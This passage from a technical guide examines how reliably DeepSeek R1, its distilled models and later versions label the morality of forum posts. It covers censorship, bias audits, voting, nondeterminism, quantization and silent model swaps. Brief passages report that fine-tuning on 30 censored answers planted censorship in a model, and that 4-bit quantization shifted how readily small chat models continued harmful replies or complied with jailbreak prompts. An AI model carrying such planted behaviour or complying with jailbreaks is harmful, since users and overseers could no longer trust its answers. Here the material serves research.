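The distilled models hardly censor at all on the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected:

| Model | Prompt language | Censored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full R1 | English | 100%, because the researchers selected the prompts this way |
| Full R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| Full R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| Full R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
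| Six distilled models | English | 0.15–0.30% |

The selection makes R1 look worse than the other models because the set leaves out any prompt that V3 or a distilled model would censor but R1 would not. This effect is far too small to explain a drop from 100% to under 1%. The reasoning samples used for distillation predate R1's final training stage, so R1 may have acquired most of this behaviour too late for it to affect the distilled models.

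Distillation can pass on censorship when the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks stayed about the same. Anyone who trains a labeller on R1's output should first remove responses with empty traces, because ordinary benchmarks won't detect the censorship.

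Newer evidence on inheritance is mixed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a company that builds distilled models. CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. The new model did not inherit V4 Flash's censorship. This was company research on a single pair of models.

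Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found the opposite in some models that Japanese companies made by retraining Chinese ones. The two results are compatible because a company that retrains a Chinese model starts from its weights and whatever they contain, while distillation can pass on only what appears in the training examples. By that reasoning, the four distilled models that DeepSeek built on Qwen could have kept something from Qwen. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers, so they would not have detected a milder political slant.

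### Does distillation restore a bias about criminals?

A labeller may also judge the same act differently depending on who commits or suffers it. In *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026) claim that small models have a strong "criminal bias", that larger instruct models lose it, and that reasoning distillation brings it back. They tested this with 50 prompts about a self-driving car with failed brakes, each setting criminals against another group.

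| Model | Reported probability of "Criminal" |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 16.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.6% |

The differences are large, but their meaning is unclear because the paper uses two opposite definitions of criminal bias. In the text, a model is biased if it consistently selects the non-criminal group, treating the label "Criminal" as enough reason to sacrifice people. In the table, bias is the probability of choosing "Criminal". The sample prompt asks which group the car should save. If the question was worded this way, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would save the criminals and the two instruct models would let them die. By the definition in the text, the instruct models were then the biased ones, and distillation reduced the bias.

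The apparent preference about criminals may instead be a tendency to print "0" or to pick whichever option comes first. In the sample prompt, two criminals are "Choice 0" and two women are "Choice 1", and the researchers measured the probability of the token "0". A model with either tendency would get a high score whoever was in the car's path. The small Qwen model in the study scored 100% on all 50 prompts, which is consistent with such a tendency. Aggarwal and colleagues describe varying the non-criminal group but not swapping the order of the choices.

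The distilled models also probably had no chance to reason before answering. The prompt asks for a choice after the reasoning, but the paper doesn't report any reasoning trace before the researchers read the probabilities. The raw probabilities of "0" and "1" were about ten times lower in the distilled models than in the instruct models, as one would expect from models about to start a trace. To adjust for this, Aggarwal and colleagues divided the probability of "0" by the combined probability of "0" and "1", but only for the distilled models. If "0" has a probability of 2% and "1" has 1%, the reported figure becomes 67%, although the model had a 97% chance of writing something else. The instruct models' figures are raw probabilities, so they are not comparable with the distilled models' figures.

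The word "restore" also implies that the distilled models once had the instruct models' restraint. But DeepSeek built both distilled models on base models, so comparing them with the instruct models can't show that distillation removed that restraint.

The researchers also looked for the bias inside the networks. In each model, they switched off the attention head with the largest effect (an attention head is a small component that draws information from earlier tokens). In the distilled models, this changed the probability of "Criminal" by at most 1.4 percentage points. Taken literally, the sign of the reported change means the probability rose when the head was off, which is odd for a component that supposedly drives the bias.

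So the experiment gives no evidence that distilled models are harsher on criminals or kinder to them. A better test would present both orders, ask whom to save and whom to sacrifice, let each model finish its trace, and compare the 70B distilled model with the instruct model it came from. The concern behind the study is still reasonable, and researchers can check it on the posts they need to label.

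### An audit for language and described groups

The audit can reuse the pilot posts from the wording test, adding a translation of each post and at least one version that describes a different person.

1. **Translate the post.** Lee, Kwon and colleagues warn in *MET* (2026) that direct translation can carry American details such as Thanksgiving into Korean or Hindi, where they mean something else. They had native speakers replace such details with local ones, for instance Naver or Kakao for Amazon. That is right for a test of local judgment, but it changes the story as well as the language. For an audit, it is safer to use neutral wording in both versions, such as "a family holiday". A bilingual reader should check the result, and the model under test should not do the translation.

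2. **Control the language of the trace.** An instruction may not be enough, as Li and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues started the trace with a word in the required language and let the model continue, which is possible with downloaded weights. The spreadsheet should record the language and length of each trace.

3. **Swap the described group.** The change should touch one detail, such as a name, nationality, religion or age, and nothing else. Some swaps need care: replacing "my boss" with "my employee" changes who has power over whom, which may matter morally.

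4. **Run the original twice.** The changes between two runs of the same post show how often verdicts change by chance. All runs should use the same model, wording and settings.

5. **Count changes in each direction.** The total shows how many labels depend on the detail, and the direction shows whether one group gets harsher treatment.

Suppose an audit changes the writer's name from English to Arabic in 200 posts. Two runs on the original posts disagree on 10 of them (5%). Runs on the original and swapped versions disagree on 26 (13%), of which 22 go from "acceptable" to "wrong" and 4 go the other way. The swap therefore accounts for roughly 8 percentage points of the disagreement, and it raises the "wrong" rate by (22 − 4) ÷ 200, or 9 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 audits.

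If 13 of the 26 changes had gone in each direction, the "wrong" rate would have stayed the same, and a summary by group would have looked fair even though 13% of the labels had changed. Small audits also need cautious reading. Madur's test of swapped details, on which DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with reasoning, had only ten cases.

As with changes of context, the target determines which changes are justified. For the dog-walker's post, the decisions might look like this:

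| Change | Opinion of US dog owners | Rule against false statements | Defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is in Chinese | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| The neighbour has a Polish name | Only if owners judge that case differently | Not justified | Not justified |
| The neighbour lives on a small pension | Only if owners judge that case differently | Not justified | Perhaps, since the money matters more to her |
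| The writer has a conviction for theft | Only if owners judge that case differently | Not justified | Hard to justify, since the act is the same |

If dog owners really do judge writers with criminal records more harshly, a label that accurately describes dog owners' opinions will reflect that harshness, so moderators should not use the label to decide whose posts to remove.

The researcher should make these decisions before seeing the results, because a change is easy to justify after it has happened. When a detail should not matter, the simplest remedy is to remove it, for example by replacing names and nationalities with neutral words before the model reads the post. Translating every post into one language at least means the model applies the same threshold to all of them. Neither remedy helps with a post about Tiananmen Square, because the sensitive detail is the subject, so such posts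 should go to another model or a person.

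## Drawing several answers and combining them into one label

R1 picks its tokens partly at random, so it can judge the dog-walker "wrong" on one run and "acceptable" on the next, even when the wording, language and details of the post stay the same. Drawing several answers shows how often the verdict changes, and combining them gives a steadier label, though not always a more accurate one. Some answers also contain no verdict.

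### How one prompt leads to different verdicts

Before the model picks a token, the temperature T changes the probability of each candidate:

new probability = old probability^(1/T), rescaled so that the candidates add up to 1

Suppose a trace has reached "The writer", and the model gives "walked" a probability of 60% and "kept" 40%. At T = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.6, they become 66% and 34%, and at T = 0 the model always writes "walked". A trace that continues with "walked" may go on to the rain and the reluctant dog, while one that continues with "kept" may go straight to the money. One random choice near the start can therefore lead to a different argument and verdict.

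The *DeepSeek-R1* model card recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6. It also advises putting all instructions in the user's message instead of a system prompt (a separate message that sets a model's general behaviour) and averaging several runs when testing the model. DeepSeek's own tests also used a top-p of 0.95, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Later models need other settings. DeepSeek says R1-0528 accepts a system prompt. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek recommends a temperature and top-p of 1.0, according to Together AI, a company that hosts open models.

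DeepSeek avoided a temperature of zero, which may seem an easy way to get repeatable labels but still leaves some variation. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that at this setting, where the model always chooses the most likely token, long-reasoning models repeated themselves more and their scores varied significantly between checkpoints.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured repetition in responses to AIME problems. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses and the 32B version in 37%.

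They attribute the loops to the small model learning its teacher's reasoning imperfectly. Suppose at some point the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The small model hasn't learned which of five possible steps is the useful one, so it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely choice, and at zero temperature the model picks it every time. A higher temperature lets the model leave the loop, but it still hasn't learned the useful step, so its traces stay longer than necessary. Most of the models looped more on harder problems. The rates may differ for forum posts, but a researcher who runs a small distilled model at zero temperature should expect some loops.

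### What voting fixes

Suppose R1 would label the dog-walker's conduct "wrong" in 70% of draws and "acceptable" in the other 30%. If a colleague repeats a single-draw run, the two labels match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the chance that both are "wrong" plus the chance that both are "acceptable".

A majority of five is steadier. If p is the chance of "wrong" in one draw, the chance that at least three of five draws say "wrong" is:

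10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7 this gives 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or 84%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Chance of "wrong" in one draw | Majority of 5 says "wrong" | Majority of 11 says "wrong" | Two single draws agree | Two five-vote runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 63% | 51% | 52% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% | 58% | 73% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% | 82% | 98% |

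Majority voting does little for posts on which the model is almost evenly split. If the model gives a post the same label in 55% of draws, the majority label from five draws is barely more repeatable than the label from a single draw.

The number of posts that are close calls varies by model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole to four models three times each, with five possible verdicts and a temperature of 0.4. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict all three times on 86.6% of posts, and GPT-4.1 did so on 96.1%. V3 is the chat model, not R1, and the figure would probably be lower at R1's recommended temperature of 0.6. For full R1, they report only that 18.7% of verdicts flipped when the prompt's layout varied, a figure that combines sampling noise with the effect of the layout.

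Finer labels vary more between draws. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare ten times per condition, with answers on five- or seven-point scales. The median share of answers that went to a model's most common choice was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Madur's models also varied more in the ethical frameworks they named than in their verdicts. The frameworks changed between draws on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode.

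### Why voting doesn't make labels more accurate by itself

Much of voting's good reputation comes from mathematics. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solves 50.4% of the 2024 AIME problems with single answers and 80.0% with the most common of 64 answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model's mistakes are spread over many numbers and the correct answer can win with a modest share of the votes. When the only labels are "wrong" and "acceptable", all the mistakes fall on the same label, so the correct one needs more than half the votes. If the defensible label is "acceptable" and the model gives it in 30% of draws, the majority of five draws will be "acceptable" only 16% of the time.

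The gains can be small even on other tasks with right answers. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), drawing more samples raised the accuracy of a model listed as DeepSeek-R1-8B by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the test.

Voting also does not remove response bias, and can make it look worse. Suppose the model says "wrong" in 60% of draws when asked whether the conduct was wrong, and in 40% when asked whether it was acceptable. With a majority vote of 11 draws, the label is "wrong" about 75% of the time under the first wording and 25% under the second. The gap between the wordings grows from 20 points to about 50, even though each label looks more settled.

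Repeating one prompt may not produce much variation. At a temperature of 1, 40% of Huang's repeated rating questions got the same answer every time. It is therefore better to run each of the four mirrored and reordered versions three times than to run one version twelve times. In the example above, the combined vote would split almost evenly, which accurately describes a model with no stance on the post.

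### Keeping the vote share

A majority label does not distinguish 6 votes out of 11 from 11 out of 11. Recording the share of votes does, but estimating the share takes more draws than finding the majority. If the true rate is 70%, the share from 20 draws will typically be within 10 points of it. With five draws, the share will be 40% or lower in about one run in six.

The share does help find fragile labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 answers to each of 200 posts and scored the spread of the verdicts from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly spread over the five options). A 10 to 5 split between two verdicts scores 0.40. At that score, the estimated chance that editing the post would flip the verdict was 35% to 55%, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 25% at a score of 0.05. To avoid counting the same noise twice, they calculated the spread from 14 draws and compared the verdicts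 on the edited posts with the remaining draw. The correlation between spread and flips was strongest for DeepSeek-V3, at 0.49.

It is risky to treat a high vote share as a sign that the label is right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that vote share tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that it is not the probability that an answer is correct. According to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's answers to a set of hard science questions were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. These results are compatible because answers with high agreement can be more accurate than the rest and still often be wrong.

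Reasoning models may be especially prone to repeating a mistake across samples, because reasoning training concentrates a model's errors on the same wrong answer, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) concludes. All of this evidence comes from questions with an answer key. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that agreement also falls when a question has several correct answers, which could be another cause of a low share for moral verdicts. R1's answers might split on the dog-walker because "wrong" and "acceptable" each fit part of what the writer did.

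The share is also a poor substitute for a survey. If 71% of dog owners object and R1 says "wrong" in 70% of draws, the match could be a coincidence unless it holds across many posts. Changing the temperature would also change R1's figure without any change in the owners' views. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that R1's kind of training, which rewards answers that can be checked, made models significantly worse at predicting disagreement on the texts where annotators disagreed most.

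Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute than drawing several answers. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a DeepSeek reasoning model reasoned for about 3,400 tokens, and its stated confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUC 0.85). A second model that read only the reasoning trace did almost as well (0.84). These were again questions with known answers, so a researcher would have to test stated confidence on moral posts before relying on it.

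### Declining to label

A researcher can also leave a post unlabelled unless enough draws agree, for example four out of five. If the model outputs "wrong" for a post 70% of the time, this rule labels the post "wrong" in 53% of runs and "acceptable" in 3%, and leaves it unlabelled in 44%. Two runs will now rarely give opposite labels, but almost half the time a human will need to label the post. A post for which the model outputs "wrong" 95% of the time is labelled "wrong" in 98% of runs.

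So the rule sets aside contested posts and keeps easy ones, which is useful if people then label the contested posts but misleading if the researcher discards them. It also affects some labels more than others. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time when they edited the posts, while verdicts that blamed only the other person flipped 8.9% of the time. Since unstable verdicts tend to split the vote, a dataset that leaves out posts with split votes will probably undercount conflicts where nobody was at fault.

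### Panels and debates

Combining votes from several models can cancel errors that only one of them makes. If five models each labelled 70% of posts correctly and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But real models' mistakes aren't independent. If all five mislabel the same 20% of posts, no voting rule can label more than 80% correctly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that errors often recurred across different runs and prompts. The models that Li and colleagues tested were on average more lenient than the forum's users, so a panel of them would probably be too lenient as well.

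The four models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed on only 70.8% of verdicts on average, so a panel of different models can show disagreement that repeated draws from GPT-4.1 alone would not. It helps to record each model's vote under its name in the spreadsheet, because the same model may always be the one that disagrees.

In a debate, the models also read each other's answers and can change their own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tried this on the 1,000 most disputed of 3,272 posts from the same forum. In one format, the models answered at the same time, then saw each other's answers before the next round. In the other, they took turns, so later speakers saw the earlier verdicts in the same round. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

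The order in which the models answered strongly affected how often they agreed. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of posts, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. When both answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only 3.1% of posts, so Claude's verdict influenced it mainly when it saw that verdict before giving its own.

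Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated both tendencies as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The DeepSeek figures below are calculated from the coefficients reported in their paper.

| Model | Repeats its own last verdict | Follows each verdict already given in the round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning off | 9.9 | 0.5 |

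DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp changed its verdicts less often than GPT-4.1, and was if anything less likely to choose a verdict that another model had just given. This firmness is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that gives nearly everything the same verdict will look firm in any debate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp cleared the poster and blamed the other person on 91% of these posts, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen had picked because commenters disagreed about them. The study did not include R1, and reasoning might change the pattern.

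Telling a model that it was in a debate was enough to change some verdicts. Gemini blamed only the other person on about 27% of posts when working alone, but on more than half in the first round of a debate, before it had seen any other answer.

The study measured agreement and changes of verdict, not accuracy, and ran each debate once. It offers no evidence that debated labels are better, and it gives good reason to distrust unanimity reached when models take turns. Separate votes take less computation and are easier to interpret. Anyone who does run a debate should save each model's verdict from before it saw the others'.

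### Answers that go missing

Some draws produce no usable answer and can't be counted in the vote. The trace may reach the output limit, sometimes because the model keeps repeating itself. The model or the hosting service may also refuse, or the program may fail to read the answer. Failure rates vary widely. Madur lost 37 of 3,000 calls to server errors and malformed output. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of how models judge word similarity, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B failed to answer within a 2,000-token limit in 22% of cases and the 7B version in 7%, apparently because they got stuck in loops. Refusals depend heavily on the service, since DeepSeek's own filter makes them far more common.

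A token limit that suits one version of a model may be too low for the next. DeepSeek reports that R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000 for the original R1, and that the limit in its tests doubled from about 32,000 to 64,000. Labeling forum posts takes far fewer tokens, but the pilot should be run again after any change of model.

Many researchers simply drop the failed responses. That would be harmless if failures struck at random, but long traces hit the limit more often, and hard cases tend to produce long traces. Suppose a collection has 600 clear posts and 400 contested ones, and responses fail on 2.5% of the clear posts and 30% of the contested ones:

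| | Clear posts | Contested posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Labelled "wrong" if nothing failed | 120 | 280 | 400 (40.0%) |
| Failed | 15 | 120 | 135 |
| Labels left | 585 | 280 | 865 |
| Labelled "wrong" among those left | 117 | 196 | 313 (36.2%) |

The reported rate of wrongdoing falls by almost four points even though none of the model's judgments have changed. Dropping failures also makes the model look more accurate than it is. If it is right on 95% of clear posts and 65% of contested ones, its accuracy would be 83% over the whole collection but 85% over the remaining labels.

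The same thing can happen within a single post. Suppose 60% of R1's traces would end in "wrong" and the rest in "acceptable", but the "wrong" traces are longer, so the limit cuts off half of them and only a tenth of the "acceptable" ones. Of every 100 draws, 30 finish with "wrong" and 36 with "acceptable", so the majority label is the opposite of the model's usual verdict, and adding more draws makes this error more likely.

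The spreadsheet should record why each answer is missing, because the remedy depends on the cause. Raising the output limit deals with unfinished traces, and raising the temperature prevents many of the loops. DeepSeek also warns in its model card that R1 sometimes skips its reasoning, and recommends starting each response with the tag that opens the trace. R1-0528 no longer needs this step. Refused items usually have to be labeled by another model or a person.

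If some posts still have no label, a researcher can report the range of possible results. In the example, the true rate of "wrong" would be 31.3% if none of the 135 unlabelled posts deserved that label and 44.8% if all of them did. If that range is too wide to answer the research question, those posts need labels before anyone analyses the rest.

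## Getting the same labels on another machine or service

A colleague who labels the same 10,000 posts with the same model and prompts on her own machine might hope to get the same output text, the same labels, or the same conclusion, such as that 41% of the posts describe a wrong act. The conclusion can stay the same even when some labels change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

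Huang sent hosted models the same moral questions again days or weeks later. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6% of its answers, but its average stance moved by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 97.5% of its answers after four weeks.

A moderator who removes posts needs the same label for each post, while a researcher who reports a percentage mainly needs the same conclusion. Identical model output is useful for finding bugs and proving that the setup hasn't changed, but it is the hardest of the three to get, even at a temperature of zero.

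### Why zero temperature does not fix the text

Even at zero temperature, where a model always picks the most likely token, rounding in the computer's arithmetic often makes the same prompt produce different text.

Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it down to 256. So the order of addition changes the total:

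(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition can differ between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute this to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this explanation because a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data.

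According to the Lab, the varying factor is the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each processor core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a list between several cores and then add the subtotals. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt can go through different arithmetic at different times.

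These differences usually have no effect because the most likely token stays the same. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run chose its most likely token, so the two texts differed from that point on.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities change between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts were about as large in three general models as in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. So if reasoning models are less repeatable, the likely reason is that their long traces contain more points where the top tokens have similar probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that the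 token probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how susceptible a prompt's output is to this variation.

### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and two instruct models at zero temperature. They ran each model in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They ran every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16, and FP32 has 16 more than BF16.

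The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations, in percentage points of accuracy and, in the last column, in tokens.

| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 | Response length on AIME, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9,190 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 9,349 |
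| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 119 |

The 9.2% amounts to fewer than three problems, since AIME has only 30. Still, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 across six A100 configurations in BF16. The gap in response length between the two kinds of model exists partly because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the instruct models only 2,048.

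On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses in BF16 diverged on 99.6% of the problems, after only 65 tokens on average, yet its accuracy varied by about one point. Accuracy doesn't reflect changes that cancel out, such as one answer becoming correct while another becomes wrong.

FP32 made most of the text identical. Only a few percent of MATH-500 problems still had diverging responses (the paper gives 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another). But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 AIME problems in all six A100 configurations.

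Yuan and colleagues also tried random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. When they averaged 16 answers per AIME problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers, BF16 varied less than FP32 (0.4 points against 0.7). This suggests that with sampling on, rounding differences affect accuracy little more than a new random seed would. Voting over several sampled answers reduces the noise from both rounding and sampling.

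### From mathematics to moral verdicts

All of these tasks were mathematics and programming, so applying the results to moral labels is an inference. The mechanism should be the same, because a reasoning trace about a dog-walker also has points where two words are almost equally likely. But how often the label changes probably depends on how contested the post is.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It counted how often models broke the rules in an insider-trading scenario. At a fixed temperature, the violation rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points over six runs of 300 trials each. If the true rate were 50%, random sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 points. Lowering the temperature should have reduced this sampling noise, but the variation did not shrink. The experiment didn't separate rounding from other causes. Neither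 did Madur's, in which models changed their verdicts on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios across three repeats.

A researcher with a local copy of the model can measure the effect of batch size by labelling a few hundred posts at zero temperature, first in batches of 1 and then in batches of 32, and counting the labels that change.

### Batch-invariant kernels and the case against them

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The Lab prompted Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the rewritten,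 batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

The kernels are slower. Generating 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. The kernels also remove only the variation caused by batching. The Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may still give different results, so a colleague who wants identical text has to match those as well.

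Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the frequencies of a model's answers should stay the same across machines, and that identical output is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a single fixed answer shows only one of them. In their experiments, scoring one deterministic answer per prompt missed failures, including rare but dangerous ones, that appeared when they sampled many answers to reworded prompts.

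They have a point about moral labels, since one fixed answer hides a near-tie. But their evidence is against relying on a single zero-temperature answer, not against using batch-invariant kernels. With these kernels, a researcher can set the temperature to 0.6, draw 12 answers with 12 recorded seeds, and in principle get the same 12 again on the same hardware. The researcher still gets a vote share and can check it by rerunning the seeds.

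### Quantized copies

Many people who run R1 locally use a quantized version, which is smaller because it stores each weight with fewer bits. DeepSeek's original weights are already in an 8-bit format, FP8, but still take up about 670 gigabytes, more than a typical machine with eight GPUs can hold.

*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared quantized copies of full R1 on nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

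| Version of full R1 | Size (GB) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, through DeepSeek's own service | about 670 | 83.5 |
| 4-bit | 377 | 82.7 |
| 3-bit, standard method | 298 | 81.4 |
| 3-bit, more bits for the most sensitive weights | 281 | 83.0 |
| 2-bit, also with a varying number of bits | 212 | 82.6 |

The losses from quantization are small, and the method seems to matter at least as much as the number of bits. When Zhao and colleagues quantized V3 to 2 bits with a standard method, its average score fell from 70.1 to 61.5. The 4-bit copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored as well as the original. Smaller models are more vulnerable. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that the 1.5B distilled model lost 1.4 points even with the best 4-bit method, and rated 3-bit copies as risky.

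An average score doesn't show how many answers changed, though. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) counted these changes in reward models and found that 4-bit quantization reversed 3.99% of one small model's 2,985 choices between two responses, while its accuracy moved by 0.03 points. This suggests that a quantized labeller could match the original's benchmark scores and still change hundreds of labels in a collection of 10,000.

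*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that quantization mostly flipped answers on which the model had been uncertain, and that 8-bit copies changed far less than 4-bit ones. It also found that the changes could affect some social groups more than others, so the audit of swapped names and groups needs to be repeated on a quantized copy.

Unlike differences in batch size, quantization can push answers in one direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared real 4-bit rounding errors in three small chat models with random errors of the same size. The effects of the random errors averaged out near zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, which suggests that their effect was systematic. The direction depended on the model. A 4-bit Qwen continued harmful replies more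 often than the original, while a 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. A quantized labeller may therefore be more or less strict than the original model.

### Chat templates and hidden instructions

The same weights can also receive different prompts. Software wraps each message in a chat template before passing it to the model, adding markers for the user's turn and sometimes extra text. Yuan and colleagues print the templates they used. The Qwen2.5 template starts with a statement that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. The Llama 3.1 template gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff and 26 July 2024 as today's date. If another host fills in the real date, its prompt changes every day. The template for the distilled models ends with the tag that opens the reasoning trace, and another host may leave that tag out.

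DeepSeek says its chat app combines the model with web search, file reading and safety checks. A researcher who pastes posts into the app is testing all of these together, and a search might find the original forum thread, including its readers' verdicts. DeepSeek now offers programmers several of these features as options, so a labelling run should record which ones were on.

### Seven models under one name

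The largest change a host can make is to replace the model. DeepSeek's change log gives this history for "deepseek-reasoner", the name under which programmers first used R1:

| From | Model behind "deepseek-reasoner" |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, reasoning on |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, reasoning on |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, reasoning on |
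| 1 December 2025 | V3.2, reasoning on |
| By 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, reasoning on |

DeepSeek announced the move to V3.1 in an e-mail to developers, *Important Update* (2025), which also said it would retire the older models. But a researcher could easily miss these changes. For example, VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reported that existing users moved to R1-0528 automatically when it came out. A labelling run from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have used three models. If a paper reports "DeepSeek-R1" results obtained through this name in October 2025, they actually came from V3.2-Exp.

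The newer names are no more stable. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and redirected requests for it to V4.1-Flash, which it offers as "deepseek-flash". On 17 October, it began serving an updated version under the same name.

### The same open model on different hosts

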